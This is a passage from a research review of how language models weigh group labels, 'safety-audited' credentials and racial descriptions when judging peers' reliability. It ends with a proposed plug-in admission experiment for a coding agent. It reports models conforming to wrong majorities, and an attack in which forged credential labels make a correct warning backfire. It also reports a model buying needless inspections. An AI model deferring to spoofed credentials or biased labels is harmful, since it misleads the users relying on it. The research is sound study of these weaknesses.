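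Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. These figures are averages over three ways of forming groups. The table shows the rates for each way separately, along with the rates when the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering.

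| Groups | Own group, direct answer | Other group, direct answer | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Same model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| No labels | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

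The colours made the largest difference, even though they were arbitrary. A model was about four times as likely to adopt a wrong answer from agents of its own colour as from agents of the other. Because every majority in the experiment was wrong, the lower rate for outsiders looks like better judgement. A model that discounted outsiders just as heavily when they were right would lose useful corrections, but the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

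When one of the seven peers was an outsider who gave the right answer, the model's agreement with a wrong majority from its own group rose to 21.4%. A correct dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference.

#### Reasoning first

Step-by-step reasoning halved the rate without labels, from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also reduced the gap between the two kinds of majority from 9.1 percentage points to 2.4, but the remaining difference, 8.1% against 5.6%, was still statistically significant. Soffer and colleagues' claim that reasoning neutralised the group effects is therefore a little too strong. They base it on the finding that, on average, neither group's rate still differed significantly from the rate without labels.

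Reasoning also uses more computation. Soffer and colleagues warn that operators who limit it to save money may bring the group effects back without noticing.

#### Safety credentials

Soffer and colleagues then replaced the group labels with safety credentials. They described some peers to the model as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and others as lacking that status. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, the model agreed with a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if the majority had credentials and 6.2% of the time if it didn't. When the model also had the credential, the rates were 23.5% and 2.9%.

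When the prompt didn't state the model's own status, the credential raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, roughly twice the effect of sharing a colour. That is a large effect for one unverified phrase in a prompt, especially since a safety audit is poor evidence that an agent can answer a physics question. Soffer and colleagues describe the credential's effect as about three times that of an arbitrary group, but the 23.5% figure combines the credential with shared membership.

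The highest rate in the experiment, 35.8%, occurred when the model and a wrong majority both had the credential and the one peer with the right answer lacked it. An attacker who could write these labels could therefore make a correct warning counterproductive.

The researchers tested the credentials only with direct answers, so whether reasoning would change the credentials' influence is unknown. They recommend verifying credentials outside the model and having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. The coding agent could similarly inspect a plug-in's code before it learns which registry the publisher belongs to, and consider the class record afterwards.

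### Instructions and results

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tried telling a model to ignore labels in a game about two urns of coloured chips. A participant reports the colour of a chip, and the model states how reliable the participant is. Every participant told the truth 80% of the time, which the model didn't know, and only the description of the participant varied.

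GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, rated participants at exactly 0.5 in 46% of cases where the description said they were Black and in 9% where it said they were white. A rating of 0.5 makes a participant's report worthless. In the remaining cases, the model rated Black participants as slightly more trustworthy (0.85 against 0.81), so averaging only those ratings would have hidden the disparity.

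With Luna set to reason less, the researchers added an instruction to treat the description as irrelevant. The model then treated the groups more evenly, mostly because it declined to judge between 63% and 93% of the participants in every group, including those with no description.

Showing models whether each report had been true worked much better. Over twelve rounds, Arnold and colleagues scored the stated reliabilities and revealed the truth after each round. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations tested. Announcing the scoring without revealing the truth usually made matters worse.

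Developers train models to be cautious about race, but a registry's name is unlikely to trigger that caution, so these effects may differ in size for registries. Even so, showing the coding agent a publisher's past results seems a better way to stop it from relying on a label than telling it to disregard the label.

### From sharing and agreeing to admitting

Chen's agents gave an empty label little weight once points were at stake, whereas the models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment responded strongly to a colour. The studies don't necessarily conflict. In the second experiment, the models lost nothing by following a majority, and the main results come from models that had to answer without reasoning. Those models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, are also much older than the strongest in Chen's study. Labels may matter most when an agent has nothing at stake and must answer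 without reasoning, but neither study varied all of these conditions together.

Sharing points and accepting an answer both differ from installing software from a stranger. There is no correct way to share points, and an agent that rewards its own group hasn't misjudged anyone's reliability, because the recipient doesn't have to do anything afterwards. Accepting an answer can be a mistake, but the models in that experiment had already solved each question alone, while the coding agent often can't tell whether a plug-in is sound. Neither experiment let the agent pay for an inspection or limit the possible damage.

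*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) studies decisions closer to the one the coding agent faces. In each of its 324 scenarios, an agent works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or take over. Chu and Huang specified all the probabilities and losses, so they could calculate the best choice at every step and the loss from each mistake.

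GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 58% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At the first step, Sonnet bought a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where none was worth its price. In 15 other scenarios, a slightly more expensive first choice would have taught the agent enough about its partner to recover the extra cost, but Sonnet made that choice only once. An agent like this could waste money on inspections and still not run the trials that would give honest newcomers a record.

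Better estimates alone may not fix such decisions. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six mistakes but made mistakes on three decisions it had previously got right. These scenarios include evidence about particular partners but no class records, so they don't show whether a model can combine the two kinds of evidence.

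### A test of admission

A suitable experiment would independently vary the group's record, the newcomer's own record and the label, then score each decision against the newcomer's true reliability, which the researcher sets in advance. A short search in October 2026 found no study that does all of this, although one may exist. Arnold and colleagues vary the label and set the true reliability, but do not include a group record. Chen varies the group's and the individual's past behavior, but uses points, which cannot be scored against a true reliability.

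Suppose the researcher creates two registries, one whose members succeed 96% of the time on average and one whose members succeed 70% of the time, with k = 20 in the hierarchical beta model. The agent sees enough past results from other members to estimate these figures. A sound plug-in earns it $10 and a bad one costs it $100. It can install the plug-in unchecked, refuse it, or pay for the same $5 inspection as in the earlier example. The agent should refuse the plug-in if the probability that it is sound is below 0.75, inspect it if the probability is between 0.75 and about 0.94, and install it unchecked if the probability is higher.

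| Newcomer's own results | Registry with 96% success | Registry with 70% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96: install unchecked | 0.70: refuse |
| 10 sound out of 10 | 0.97: install unchecked | 0.80: inspect |
| 5 sound out of 10 | 0.81: inspect | 0.63: refuse |

An agent that looked only at the class would install the plug-in at the bottom of the 96% column without inspecting it, and would end up about $12.40 worse off on average than if it had inspected. An agent that looked only at the newcomer would treat both registries alike, and would have no basis for a decision in the top row.

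The label should make no difference to any of these decisions. To test this, the researcher would swap the registries' names between runs, so that each name goes with each record equally often, and tell the agent that it belongs to one registry, the other or neither. Any remaining effect of the name or of shared membership would be a mistake, and its cost could be measured in dollars. A further condition with the names but no records would show how much the names alone affect the agent's decisions.

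The agent should also state a probability before it decides, because it may estimate well and choose badly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a suitable scoring method, which converts the model's probabilities and the true base rates to log-odds and fits a line through them. For newcomers without any results, the line would have a slope of 1 and pass through zero if the agent used the class record correctly, and would have a slope of 0 if the agent ignored it.

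If k is changed from 20 to 0.27, the newcomer's own results should count for much more, so the same agent should respond differently to the same ten plug-ins. The researcher could also add a failure by another member, caused in some runs by a stolen key and in others by a build tool that all the members use. A careful receiver would become much more cautious about the newcomer only if the build tool was the cause. Every condition would need several wordings, because rewriting Chen's prompt in plain prose made some models stop using a group's history.
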